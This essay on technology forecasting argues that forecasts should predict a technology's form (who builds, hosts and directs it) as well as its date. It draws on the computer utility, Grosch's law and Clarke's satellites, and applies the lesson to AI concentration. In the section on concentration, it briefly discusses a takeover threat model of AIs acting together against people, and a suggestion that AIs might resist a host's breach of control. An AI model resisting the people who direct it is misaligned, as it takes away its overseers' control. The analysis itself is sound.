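# Forecasting what form AI will take, not only when it will arrive

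## Function, date and form in a technology forecast

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and techniques people will invent, what they will be able to do and when they will arrive. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a 2010 chapter by the US National Research Council, traces this history. A committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote an early survey, *Toward New Horizons*, for the Army Air Forces in 1945. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, then revise their own. Private companies took up forecasting in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s.

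Traditional forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict the year in which a machine will pass some test or do some job as well as a person. A forecaster can get the date right and still be wrong about what sort of machine will do the job, where it will run and who will own it. So it helps to separate three parts of a forecast. *Function* is what the technology will do, *date* is when it will do it, and *form* is what kind of thing it turns out to be.

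### Bush's forecast of 1945

In *As We May Think*, Vannevar Bush (1945) predicted "advanced arithmetical machines" that would run at least a hundred times as fast as those of the day. Nineteen years later, in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Martin Greenberger (1964) wrote that "in a functional sense" Bush had scored "a virtual bull's-eye". Greenberger divided the prediction into six parts: the machines would be electrical, far more versatile than accounting machines, adaptable to many kinds of work, controlled by instructions, exceedingly fast at complex computation, and able to record results in reusable form. By 1964 the United States probably had more than twenty thousand computers, and the fastest did millions of operations a second.

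The phrase "in a functional sense" is needed because Bush had not assumed stored programs, which a machine holds in its own memory, or transistors or magnetic-core memory. A control card or film would direct his machine, and a roomful of young women with keyboard punches would feed it instructions and data. Every few minutes it would deliver sheets of results. This was a fair picture of office computing for a couple of decades, when businesses did employ rooms full of punch operators, but a poor guide to what came afterwards.

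The same essay describes a second machine, the memex, a desk with translucent screens, a keyboard and levers. One person would use it to keep a whole library on microfilm and link the items into trails. Bush correctly predicted that individuals would one day own such a machine, but he was wrong about nearly everything inside it. He also assigned arithmetic and reading to separate machines. Stored programs made that division unnecessary, because a general-purpose computer can do either job with different instructions.

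Bush wrote that he had ignored "means as yet unknown", which might arrive any day as the vacuum tube had. He defended this choice by arguing that "prophecy based on extension of the known has substance". This is a reasonable policy, and it explains what he got right and wrong. In 1945 people already wanted to calculate faster and to find things in a library, so he could project those wishes forward, but some of the parts needed to satisfy them did not exist yet.

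But Greenberger's verdict is somewhat generous. Many different machines would fit the description "electrical, fast and versatile", and Bush gave no year for the arithmetical machines, so he could not be wrong about the date. A forecast can get the date wrong even when the idea is right, as Bush's own remarks on Charles Babbage show. Babbage's nineteenth-century idea for a great calculating machine "was sound enough", but the machine cost too much to build and maintain with the methods of the time.

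### What form includes

A technology's form is both physical and organizational. Physical form covers a machine's size, its location, and whether it does one job or many. ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer of 1946, and a three-pound laptop of 2010 both compute, but ENIAC weighed 27 tons, needed a building, and had a fraction of the laptop's power. Organizational form covers how many systems there are, who makes and runs them, and who decides what they do.

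Forecasters have paid more attention to the physical side of a technology than to its ownership and direction. The National Research Council's chapter defines technology forecasting as prediction of a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion. That list includes size but not ownership or direction, unless "characteristics" is read broadly enough to cover them. The same chapter does cite Joseph Martino, who in 1983 wanted forecasters to consider managerial and political dimensions too. The omission is still odd, because the chapter's own test of a good forecast is whether people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. Many decisions about a technology, such as whom to license or what to inspect, depend on who has it.

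Writers on AI have a classification of their own, and form has no category there either. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sorted predictions into four types:

- Timeline and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing Turing's test of conversation by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional: if certain things hold, certain results will follow.
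- Plans are claims that a particular method will work, for instance building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements cover obstacles, proofs of impossibility and remarks about the whole field.

Scenarios often assume claims about form without forecasting them. Armstrong and colleagues give the example that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Those two conditions are claims about the AI's form, and a forecaster still has to predict whether they will hold. Forecasts of dates are speculative too. The same study found that timeline predictions varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and non-experts.

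*Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that knowing which changes come early would guide action at least as much as knowing the timeline. It compares several paths to very advanced AI. On one, AI changes little until a sudden breakthrough, which makes it urgent to prepare for automating safety research. On another, AI first becomes part of the infrastructure through which people find information and make decisions, working in the background instead of acting as a separate agent. That path favours groundwork for large-scale coordination. The order of changes is a different question from the form AI takes, but the infrastructure path is partly a claim about form, which a forecast of dates alone would not reveal.

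### Who makes AI, who runs it and who directs it

A few technical terms make organizational form easier to discuss. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models. In *training*, an algorithm creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, based on a very large number of examples. *Inference* is running a trained model to get an answer or an action. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

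Training a leading AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. A single model can be used in thousands of products and run in many copies at once, so the number of AIs depends on the purpose of the count. Someone worried about a flaw from training would count one AI, while someone interested in what the copies are doing would count many.

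People had argued about whether AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly present abilities to vastly greater ones, would be fast or slow. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed instead a spectrum from concentrated takeoff, "within one organization in one country", to distributed takeoff across many organizations and countries. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, agreed that this mattered but thought the word "concentrated" was too vague to support the argument. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024), he split it into three dimensions.

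Concentration of *development* is the degree to which a few actors make the most advanced models. It can be measured by shares of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. Concentration of *service provision* is the degree to which a few actors host models and give users access to them. Concentration of *control* concerns who directs AI systems and chooses their tasks. Its extremes range from every major system obeying the US president to billions of users each directing their own, or billions of AI agents pursuing separate aims.

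With open-weight models, one organisation can develop a model and another can provide it as a service. Few organisations can afford to train a strong model, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how organisations without specialised chips can download smaller versions of models that others have trained, run them on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs. A few developers can therefore supply a very large number of hosts. These hosts also gain much of the control over the model, because they can remove the developer's safety restrictions.

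Barnett judged in October 2024 that development was becoming concentrated, that service provision was probably consolidating, and that control remained spread among users. Two people could therefore disagree about whether AI was concentrated and both be right, if they meant different kinds of concentration. A common fear is that the world's powerful AIs will act together as one agent with aims hostile to people. That fear assumes that control is concentrated in the AI itself, and Barnett thought it much less pressing where many users direct many systems. This conclusion is weaker than the distinction it rests on, because copies of one model share whatever tendencies training gave them, and giving them different tasks does not remove a shared flaw. Barnett also cites users who retrain their own copies, but this answers the objection only if the retraining corrects the flaw.

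A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* disputed the scheme itself, arguing that its three dimensions form a chain of dependence. The commenter expected whoever dominates development or hosting to cut everyone else off during takeoff, and argued that if development and hosting are both diffuse, control must be diffuse too.

Barnett answered with the example of rented servers. Amazon hosts computers for other businesses and has the final say over them in a conflict. But it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all those machines itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs. Contracts and law could strengthen the customer's position, just as a bank hosts an account but is not free to spend the money in it. Barnett added that the AIs might resist a breach. He conceded that appearances could mislead, and that a government able to nationalise AI might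 have held control all along, but he considered this a mistake about who had control rather than a flaw in the concept.

This works as a defence of the vocabulary, but it is a weaker reason to expect control to stay with users, and an episode from June 2026 counts against it. The US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them worldwide. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*, reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Customers lost access even though the company did not want to cut them off and had commercial reasons to keep them. The commenter had pictured a developer seizing its advantage, but here a state acted through the developer, which is closer to Barnett's concession about governments than to his point about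 revenue. The episode also weakens the commenter's last claim, because a state with enough authority over many separate hosts could direct them all.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out a limit to the cut-off: a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Once others hold copies, neither the developer nor a government acting through it can switch them all off, though the developer can decline to publish the next model. The commenter's chain therefore gives more control over users who rent access than over those who hold copies.

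### One forecast, four worlds

The forecast "AI will do most office work by 2032" gives a function and a date but no form. It would need more precise wording before anyone could score it, since "most" might refer to hours, tasks or wages. Even then, it could come true in at least four quite different worlds.

| World | Where the models run | Who makes them | Who hosts them | Who sets their tasks |
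| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National project | A few guarded data centres | One government-led project | The same project | The government |
| Rented workforce | Large commercial data centres | Three companies | The same three companies | Hundreds of millions of customers |
| Published weights | Ordinary server rooms in many countries | A few developers, who release the weights | Thousands of hosting firms and employers | Whoever runs a copy |
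| Office appliances | Small machines on the premises | Hundreds of firms, each with a model for one job, such as bookkeeping | Each employer | Each employer |

The national project is the least familiar of these, but people discuss steps towards it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental work). One attraction is that a single project would have no Western rival to race against, although teams inside it might still race each other. The rented workforce is Barnett's server analogy on a larger scale.

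Machines would do the same share of office work in all four cases, but a government that discovered a dangerous fault in a widely used model in 2033 would face a different problem in each. Under the national project, one order would stop the model, along with most of the country's office work. With a rented workforce, officials would need three companies to cooperate. With published weights, they could warn people and ask them to stop using the model, but some copies would keep running. With office appliances, a fault in the bookkeeping model would not affect the rest of the office, but it might take a long time for anyone to notice that thousands of separate firms had the same fault.

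The date gives some evidence about the form. Because 2032 is close, whatever does the office work will probably descend from the methods of 2026, with very expensive training runs that few organisations can pay for. This makes the office appliances less likely, or at least the hundreds of independent makers. It does not help a forecaster choose among the other three worlds, because the same training run could produce any of them. A developer that publishes its weights moves its customers from the rented workforce to published weights, and cannot move them back. A legislature that nationalises the three companies turns the rented workforce into a national project. A small number of people make these choices, and a trend line for what AI can do by a given year contains very little information about what they will choose.

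## Central machines or personal ones: the computer utility forecast

In the mid-1960s, many computer experts expected people to buy computing as they bought electricity. A few large machines would do the work, and customers would reach them over telephone lines and pay for what they used. Supporters called this the *computer utility*. The forecast was wrong about how computing would be organized, and the error is unusually well documented because the forecasters explained their reasoning and several gave dates.

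The idea of a computer utility grew out of *time-sharing*. Most computers of the 1950s ran jobs in batches, so a programmer handed in a deck of punched cards and waited for the printout. A time-shared computer switches among the programs of many people at separate terminals, so fast that each person seems to have a private machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated such a system in November 1961. Robert Fano's *The Computer Utility and the Community* (1967) describes its later form, in which about 180 terminals, some in people's homes, could dial either of two large IBM computers. Each computer served up to 30 people at once and usually answered small requests within a few seconds.

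### Greenberger's argument

Martin Greenberger, also at MIT, gave the fullest early statement of the forecast in the 1964 essay that praised Bush. He began by saying that computing, like electricity, is useful for almost anything. Electricity runs machinery, carries messages and makes heat and light, while a computer calculates, edits text, controls instruments and plays games. Computers had once been too unreliable to support a computing service, but better components had largely solved that problem. Three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about thirty thousand additions, and computing was getting cheaper while electricity rates had not changed in twenty years.

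Computing had not spread through industry as electricity had, partly because it was hard to sell in small amounts. A power company can supply one watt-hour as easily as a thousand, but a time-shared computer has to supervise its users' programs and move them around its memory. Greenberger thought this could raise the real cost to several times the apparent one. He expected new machines designed for sharing to fix most of the problem.

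He then listed three qualifications to the analogy:

- Anyone can flip a switch to get electricity, but computers were forbidding and far away from most of the people who might use them.
- An electrical appliance has its function built in. A general-purpose computer does nearly everything itself and uses the terminal for little except input and output.
- Electricity is a uniform product that flows one way. Computing on a shared machine is a dialogue, and the user steers it.

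Greenberger believed the first two differences would shrink. He pointed out that most electrical appliances had arrived well after the power grid. All three differences made him less sure how computer utilities would develop, but he still expected them to develop.

Greenberger's argument about ownership was mainly about capital. Nobody can store computing, so a supplier must own enough equipment for the busiest hour and leave some of it idle the rest of the time. Electricity companies had the same problem, and they also had to build power lines, which competitors would have duplicated wastefully. Those were the usual reasons for making them regulated monopolies. A computer utility could use existing telephone lines, which weakened the case for monopoly, but it would need another large investment in software. The programs that ran the service would be enormous and might be useless on any other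 machine, and every competitor would have to write its own. This "may tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly", Greenberger wrote. He also thought competition would encourage imagination and hard work, but he expected that even a private industry would probably have "one or two firms of giant proportions" at its head.

The essay predicted what computers would be used for about as well as Bush's did. Greenberger described payment cards that a shop's terminal would check against a central record, stock trading without floor specialists, catalogue shopping from home, and the sale of data collected as a by-product of these services. All of these now exist, and supplying them did not require a regulated monopoly. He also acknowledged that some large companies might keep their own computing plants, as some kept their own generators, but the possibilities he listed for the industry did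 not include a computer cheap enough for one person to own.

### Dates and market forecasts

Fano wrote that networks offering computing to the general public were technically possible "over the next decade". He left open whether the service would become a monopoly. Customers would want to reach their banks, shops and business partners through one system, but separate companies could provide that by connecting their computers, just as banks accept one another's cheques. He also divided the industry into four jobs: making the machines, carrying the data, running the service, and publishing programs for a royalty. He asked whether the public would gain if one company did several of these jobs, and said hardly anyone had thought about it.

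Manley Irwin, who worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, gave a firmer date. In 1966 he wrote that data centres were "expected to sell computational power to the general public" within a decade. The FCC opened an inquiry into the matter that November.

The chapter *Timesharing* in History of Computer Communications, an online history, collects business forecasts for time-sharing. General Electric (GE), the first manufacturer to emphasise time-sharing, projected that 75% of all computers would support it by 1970. IBM, which had been slow to take it up, expected time-sharing to make up 30% of the computer market. *Business Week* predicted a time-sharing market worth $2.5 billion within five years. By 1969 GE's managers were planning on the assumption that "within a couple of decades" an in-house computer would be as rare as a company-owned generating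 plant, as *Fortune* reported that October.

Sales at the time gave these forecasters some support. In 1966 about 800 service bureaus, firms that did computing for other companies, took in $650 million, and their revenue was growing by 40% a year. Programmers were also scarce, and companies that rented computing got expertise along with it. Jeffery Stein, who had worked in the business, recalled at the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009) that many customers could not have done their own computing even with free computers, because they could not hire the staff.

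GE's 75% claim is weaker than it looks, because a computer can support time-sharing and still sit in its owner's basement, serving only the owner's employees. At the museum's workshop, the historian Thomas Haigh distinguished time-sharing as an operating system technique from the business of selling it to outsiders. The technique is still in use. When GE sold its computer operations to Honeywell in 1970, it kept its time-sharing division in the United States and Canada, even though the division had never made a profit and GE had been offered as much as $200 million for it.

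### Grosch's law

The main economic argument for large central machines was a rule of thumb from Herbert Grosch, an early computer scientist. *Grosch's law* holds that a computer's performance rises with the square of its price:

performance = *k* × price²

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the technology of the time. Dividing price by performance gives the cost of each operation, 1 / (*k* × price), which falls as the price of the machine rises.

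| Price of the machine | Performance | Cost per operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1/10 |

If ten firms each buy a machine of price 1, they get ten units of computing between them. If they pool the money and buy one machine of price 10, they get a hundred units, so each firm has ten times as much computing for the same money. Anyone who believed the law had good reason to expect firms to share larger and larger machines, up to the largest that engineers could build.

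The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's 1953 statement of the rule. A multiplication on a desk calculator then cost about four cents, while a large computer did a million an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent. By Grosch's rule, this hundredfold saving required a machine ten thousand times as fast.

Lee Selwyn reviewed the evidence for the advantage of large machines in his MIT thesis, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970). Kenneth Knight had compared machines introduced in the same year and found the advantage of size to be even greater than Grosch thought. In Knight's estimates, performance rose with price to the power of about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, so doubling the price bought roughly six to nine times the performance. Selwyn added running costs, using data on 1,039 US government installations,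 and found that when hardware rent doubled, total operating expenses rose by only about 70%. He then examined nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing firms, judging which sizes were efficient by what firms had chosen to install, and concluded that firms behaved as if large machines were significantly cheaper to use.

There are two reasons to trust this less than Selwyn did. First, The Shape of Code refitted some of Knight's data and also found economies of scale, but the results for individual years were not close to a square law. It considers later tests weak because of noisy samples and faulty regressions. Second, all these studies measured prices, which manufacturers can set however they like. Selwyn thought competition made this a minor worry, but Grosch wrote in *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a column in Computerwoche, that companies had used his law for pricing, so that it partly became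 "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He also wrote that some of the costs were "the wildest kind of guesswork" when he drew the first version on a scrap of graph paper in about 1950.

Selwyn also reported that the overwhelming majority of installed computers were fairly small. Owners liked the prestige of having a machine, worried about the security of data held by someone else, and wanted to be able to use the computer at short notice. Programs written for one machine seldom ran on another, so moving to a shared system meant paying to rewrite them. Computing was also a small part of most companies' costs, which made the possible savings easy to ignore. So even before small computers became cheap, many buyers were turning down the savings that the forecast relied on.

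The law failed when buyers could choose between machines built with different technologies, because the constant *k* is the same only for computers that use the same technology. Cost per operation is 1 / (*k* × price), so a machine with a hundredth of the price of a large one costs less per operation if its *k* is more than a hundred times as large. Microprocessors, which put a computer's whole central processor on one chip, raised *k* enormously for small machines.

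*Grosch's law re-revisited*, a paper from 1985, found that the law seemed to hold within each size class of computer but not between classes. Two years later, *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought twice the computing. In that case, ten firms that pooled their money would get the same amount of computing as they would have had separately, and would also have to pay for the telephone lines.

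Grosch was not persuaded. In his Computerwoche column, apparently from the late 1970s, he argued that a $5,000 desktop machine was useless until its owner added disks, memory, printers and software, and that it was then no longer cheap. His argument was reasonable for the machines of the day but a poor guide to the 1980s, when people could buy a complete small computer and its software in a shop.

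### How small computers displaced the utility

Early on, telephone charges made time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer, according to History of Computer Communications. Its source is Irwin's 1966 article, so at least one of the forecasters knew about the problem.

Terminals and communications made up about 20% of the cost of running MIT's system, and Fano expected that in most cases they would eventually cost more than the computing. That would weaken the case for a central utility, because a bigger central machine would save money only on the smaller part of the bill, while a computer on the desk needs no telephone line. Fano also wrote that computers had become cheap enough for efficient use to be no longer "an overriding consideration", which removes much of the economic reason for sharing one. He does not seem to have drawn that conclusion,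 perhaps because he wanted people to share computers so that they could build on each other's work. Users of MIT's system had written more than half of its standard commands, and the average user had links to 27 files or programs belonging to others.

Time-sharing firms first lost customers to minicomputers, which were small enough for a single department to buy. Ninety-one new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. At the Computer History Museum workshop, Mike Wyman, formerly of Interactive Data Corporation, recalled that "Departments would buy a mini" and stop renting. By the early 1980s a company could also install IBM software that let its own mainframe provide the services that time-sharing firms had been selling. Companies that did this still used time-sharing but no longer bought it from a utility.

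The microprocessor came from an attempt to simplify a calculator. Richard Langlois (2021) recounts in *Disintermediation* that the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel in 1969 for a set of special-purpose chips. Ted Hoff, the Intel engineer in charge, thought the design too complicated and proposed one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to the job. Intel had it working by 1971. A manufacturer could now make a single design in huge numbers and sell it for thousands of uses, so the design cost per chip was very low.

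In January 1975 a magazine advertised the Altair, a computer kit built around Intel's 8080 microprocessor. The chip's list price was $360, but the Altair's maker, Ed Roberts, got it for $75 by buying in volume and sold the whole kit for $379. He had promised his bank 400 sales and received about 4,000 orders. Once assembled, the Altair was a box with lights and switches and no software, hardly a rival to a mainframe. Hobbyists and small firms supplied the missing parts, and established companies were slow to see a market. Hewlett-Packard turned down a personal computer design from its employee Steve Wozniak. Apple, the company he founded with Steve Jobs, had revenues of $750,000 in its 1977 financial year and $983 million in 1983.

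So economies of scale persisted, but they came from making many copies of a small machine instead of building one large one. Grosch's law described only the advantage of a larger machine, so a forecaster could have measured it perfectly in 1969 and still failed to predict the effect of mass production.

Former time-sharing managers at the 2009 workshop disagreed about what ended their industry. Several blamed minicomputers and personal computers. Nick Rawlings, formerly of National CSS, blamed the software. His company sold word processing and spreadsheets by the hour, and nobody would pay "even five bucks an hour" for something they could run on their own PC. Stein pointed to the growing supply of trained people. Wyman's account fits the evidence best. He thought different changes had taken away different parts of the business until too little remained. The speakers were recalling events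 from twenty or more years earlier, but they put the end of the business in the mid-to-late 1980s, before most companies had the internet.

Some services outlasted the rest. Interactive Data Corporation continued to sell access to its financial databases, and GE's division transmitted business documents between companies. Customers could not replace these services with a faster desktop computer, because the value lay in information that came from elsewhere.

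### What Moore wrote in 1965

Gordon Moore is famous for predicting in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. People also credit him with foreseeing the personal computer. Intel's company history page *Moore's Law graph* quotes him as writing that integrated circuits would lead to "such wonders as home computers", with an ellipsis between that phrase and the next item on his list.

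Quoting Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* only as far as "home computers" omits the important phrase "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". The next paragraph begins with the claim that "the biggest potential lies in the production of large systems".

Moore had the best trend line in the industry, but he could not tell from it which kind of machine people would have at home. Cheaper components would help to build home computers, but also terminals and the large computers they connected to. Moore's hedge accurately stated what he knew. The shortened quotation makes him look more certain than he was about the form computers would take.

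### The return of central computing

About forty years after Greenberger's essay, computing began to move back to large data centres. The writer Nicholas Carr predicted this in 2005 in *The End of Corporate Computing*. By 2015, Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing over the internet, was taking in $8 billion a year.

Carr returned to the comparison with electricity, noting that factories had at first generated their own power. In 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and only 3,600 central stations. Better turbines, alternating current and long-distance lines then made central supply cheaper, and the utilities' share of the country's electricity rose from 40% in 1907 to 70% in 1920 and 80% in 1930. A forecast based on the number of plants in 1902 could easily have favored private generation.

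Carr thought companies were wasting computers in the same way. One study of six corporate data centres found that most of their 1,000 servers used only 10% to 35% of their processing power. IBM put the figure for desktop computers at 5%. A supplier with many customers can even out their demand and keep its machines busier. If the average server is 20% busy, one machine could in principle do the work of five, though in practice customers' busy hours overlap. Greenberger had treated idle capacity as an expense for the utility, but Carr saw that there is even more of it when companies own their computers separately.

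The two men also disagreed about what happens at the customer's end. A computer does almost everything itself and leaves little to the terminal, and Greenberger had seen this as a weakness in the analogy. Carr considered it an advantage. A power company cannot run a customer's washing machine from the power station, but a computing company can run the customer's software and supply the processing.

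Carr admitted in 2015 that he had got "plenty of things wrong" but judged the article right on the main point. That seems fair, though he had written that true utility computing would arrive only when an outside supplier took over all of a company's computing, and Amazon's revenue does not show that this had happened.

The 1960s forecasters who gave dates were wrong, not just early. Irwin's decade ended in 1976, the year after the Altair. Fano's ended in 1977, when Apple brought out its first mass-market machine. *Fortune*'s couple of decades ran out in about 1989, as the time-sharing business was disappearing. By each deadline, computing was supposed to have moved to central machines, but it was moving away from them. GE could not have kept its time-sharing division waiting another twenty-five years for the forecast to come true.

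The undated claim that people would one day rent computing from large data centres is better described as early, but part of the reasoning behind it had failed. Cloud companies do not depend on Grosch's law. Their data centres contain great numbers of machines built from mass-produced chips, and The Shape of Code attributes the savings to bulk purchasing and to spreading fixed costs. Fast, cheap communications removed the obstacle that Irwin had reported. Shared information, which mattered so much to Fano, became more valuable as more people connected. When a reader of Carr's blog predicted that computing would spread out again, as electricity was doing with solar panels, Carr replied that much of the appeal of large cloud services was how easily people could share data through them.

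The industry is also organized differently from the regulated monopoly or one or two giant firms that Greenberger expected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are giants, but they compete with each other and with smaller hosts, and a customer can buy the connection from one company, the hosting from another and the software from a third. Fano's picture of separate, connected companies was closer, though he was careful not to present it as a prediction. Customers also kept their own computers. Workshop participants argued about whether a PC running Google's word processor was just a "dumb terminal" again. It can behave like one, but unlike a teletypewriter of 1965, it can also do a great deal without the data centre.

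This makes it hard to defend the usual moral, that small machines beat big ones. In 2005, according to Carr, many large technology companies and their customers considered centrally supplied computing laughable. They were projecting the personal computer forward just as GE had projected the mainframe. People who expect AI to repeat the move from mainframes to personal computers are relying on only half of this history, since computing later moved back toward central suppliers. Where computing takes place has depended on the price of processing compared with the price of communication, and on how much users need data that other people hold. These factors change at different speeds, so a forecast of form needs a date as much as a forecast of function does. For example, the prediction that companies would rent their computing from a utility was bad for 1989 and fairly good for 2015.

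## Large machines or small ones, and how often forecasts of form fail

The failure of the computer utility forecast may not have been just bad luck, because people who wrote about communications satellites, cheap computers, electric motors and machines for AI made the same mistake. They foresaw much of what the technology would do but pictured the wrong machine doing it.

### Clarke's crewed satellites

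In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, a Royal Air Force radar officer who later became famous for science fiction, proposed two kinds of satellite in *Peacetime Uses for V-2 Rocket*, a letter to the British magazine Wireless World. The first was a small rocket that would circle just outside the atmosphere and broadcast readings from about 100 pounds of instruments. Clarke thought it would probably fly within five or ten years. The second, which he put "perhaps half a century ahead", would relay television and microwaves. A satellite at the right distance takes 24 hours to orbit the Earth, so above the equator it stays over the same spot, and three of them could cover nearly the whole planet.

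He described the relay in more detail that October in *Wireless World* (1945). Rockets would carry up materials for a space station with living quarters and laboratories, and a regular service would bring supplies and fresh crews. A mirror fifty metres in radius would collect more than 10,000 kilowatts of sunlight to drive a steam engine, though he said photoelectric devices might one day use the light more directly.

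Early Bird, the first commercial satellite in the 24-hour orbit, went up in April 1965 with no crew. It weighed 85 pounds, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Commercial Communications Satellites*. It was about as heavy as the instruments Clarke had expected in orbit within a decade, and nothing like the station he had expected in half a century.

The historian David Whalen, in *The Rise and Fall of COMSAT*, estimates that Clarke's stations would have weighed hundreds of tons. Broadcasting did not require anything that large. Clarke calculated that one station could broadcast to half the globe with about 1.2 kilowatts, and thought 50 watts might be enough. The stations needed a crew because radio equipment in 1945 used vacuum tubes, which wear out, and somebody had to change them.

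This mistake about form also made Clarke's forecast of the date wrong. Joseph Charyk, president of the satellite company Comsat, later asked him when he had expected communications satellites to arrive. Clarke said after 2000, because crewed flights to that height would not be common before then. In his foreword to Tedeschi (1989), *Live Via Satellite*, he explained that miniaturization and the transistor had let "tiny robots" do the work of inhabited stations. He did not apologize for missing this, and he still thought that space communications might not be wholly reliable until a mechanic could go up and replace a part that cost a few cents.

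Clarke ended the October article by advising that it was hardly worth putting much effort into long-distance relay chains on the ground. A government that took this advice would have waited twenty years for a substitute, though his own February estimate implied a wait of fifty.

Engineers who had transistors also misjudged the form, even looking only a few years ahead. In 1954, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, compared several satellite designs, including a simple reflector, a repeater in a lower orbit and a repeater in the 24-hour orbit. But in March 1959 he and his colleague Rudolf Kompfner published a rather negative assessment of the 24-hour satellite, which seemed to need propulsion, large antennas and so much power that no American rocket could lift it. AT&T instead built Telstar for a low orbit, where a working system would need 12 to 15 satellites.

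Harold Rosen, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, thought there must be a way to build a lighter satellite. His company's satellite, Syncom, kept itself steady by spinning. In 1962 the Defense Department cancelled Advent, its own much heavier 24-hour satellite, and people thought this was the end of 24-hour satellites, as Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites*. But Syncom worked the following year. Comsat had raised enough money for dozens of satellites in medium orbits, but it bought Early Bird from Hughes. By 2021 more than 500 active satellites occupied the orbit Clarke had described, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*.

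### Bell's price forecasts

In 1975 Gordon Bell was head of research and development at Digital Equipment Corporation, a maker of minicomputers. He forecast that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, then priced at $1,000,000, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He also expected a single-user machine with 64 kilobytes, such as an organizer or a calculator, to sell for $100. Both predictions came true, as Bell and Jim Gray reported in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997). Bell did not foresee that high-volume manufacturing would push prices down further and allow companies to sell a hundred million personal computers a year.

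A fall from $1,000,000 to $8,000 over 22 years is about 20% a year, which is also the rate at which Bell and Gray say the prices of complete computer systems typically improve. A forecaster who extended that trend could have got the price right, but the forecast would have described the shared computer of 1975 at 1/125 of its price. People share a million-dollar computer because they have to. At $8,000, a company can start buying computers for individuals. This brings in new buyers, whom a curve fitted to old prices does not include, and leads to longer production runs and still lower prices.

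In a 1972 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bell predicted that a new, cheaper class of computer would appear every decade and that semiconductor companies would end up making computers. He also predicted that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. In *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk from the late 1990s, he explained that he made this mistake because, as an engineer, he could not see beyond the next two generations of products, each of which took three years.

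The same talk describes a panel of experts that the US Naval Supply Command assembled in 1969 to forecast computing over the next fifteen years. The panel expected large memories to hold about four megabytes. Memory at the time consisted of tiny magnetic rings called cores, which seemed likely to still be in production at the end of the 1970s. Semiconductor memory replaced them during that decade. Bell judged most of the panel's predictions to be inaccurate.

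### A motor on every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, a factory usually had one engine or water wheel, which turned steel shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change to electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept all the shafts, so one large motor in a textile mill might drive more than a thousand looms. Group drive came next, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Unit drive, which put a motor on each machine, became widespread only in the 1920s.

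During the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, and a simple calculation supported them. Suppose that ten lathes each need five horsepower at peak load. They rarely all peak at once, so a single motor of seven to ten horsepower can run the group. Ten separate motors must each be able to supply five horsepower, or fifty in total. In practice, separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one.

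The calculation was correct but left out the larger effect, which was on output. Driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of the cost of making a product, and probably closer to a twentieth. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported that electric driving often increased output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 20% rise in output cuts the cost of labor and equipment for each item by a sixth, while doubling the cost of driving the machinery, if it is a twentieth of the total, adds only 5%. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

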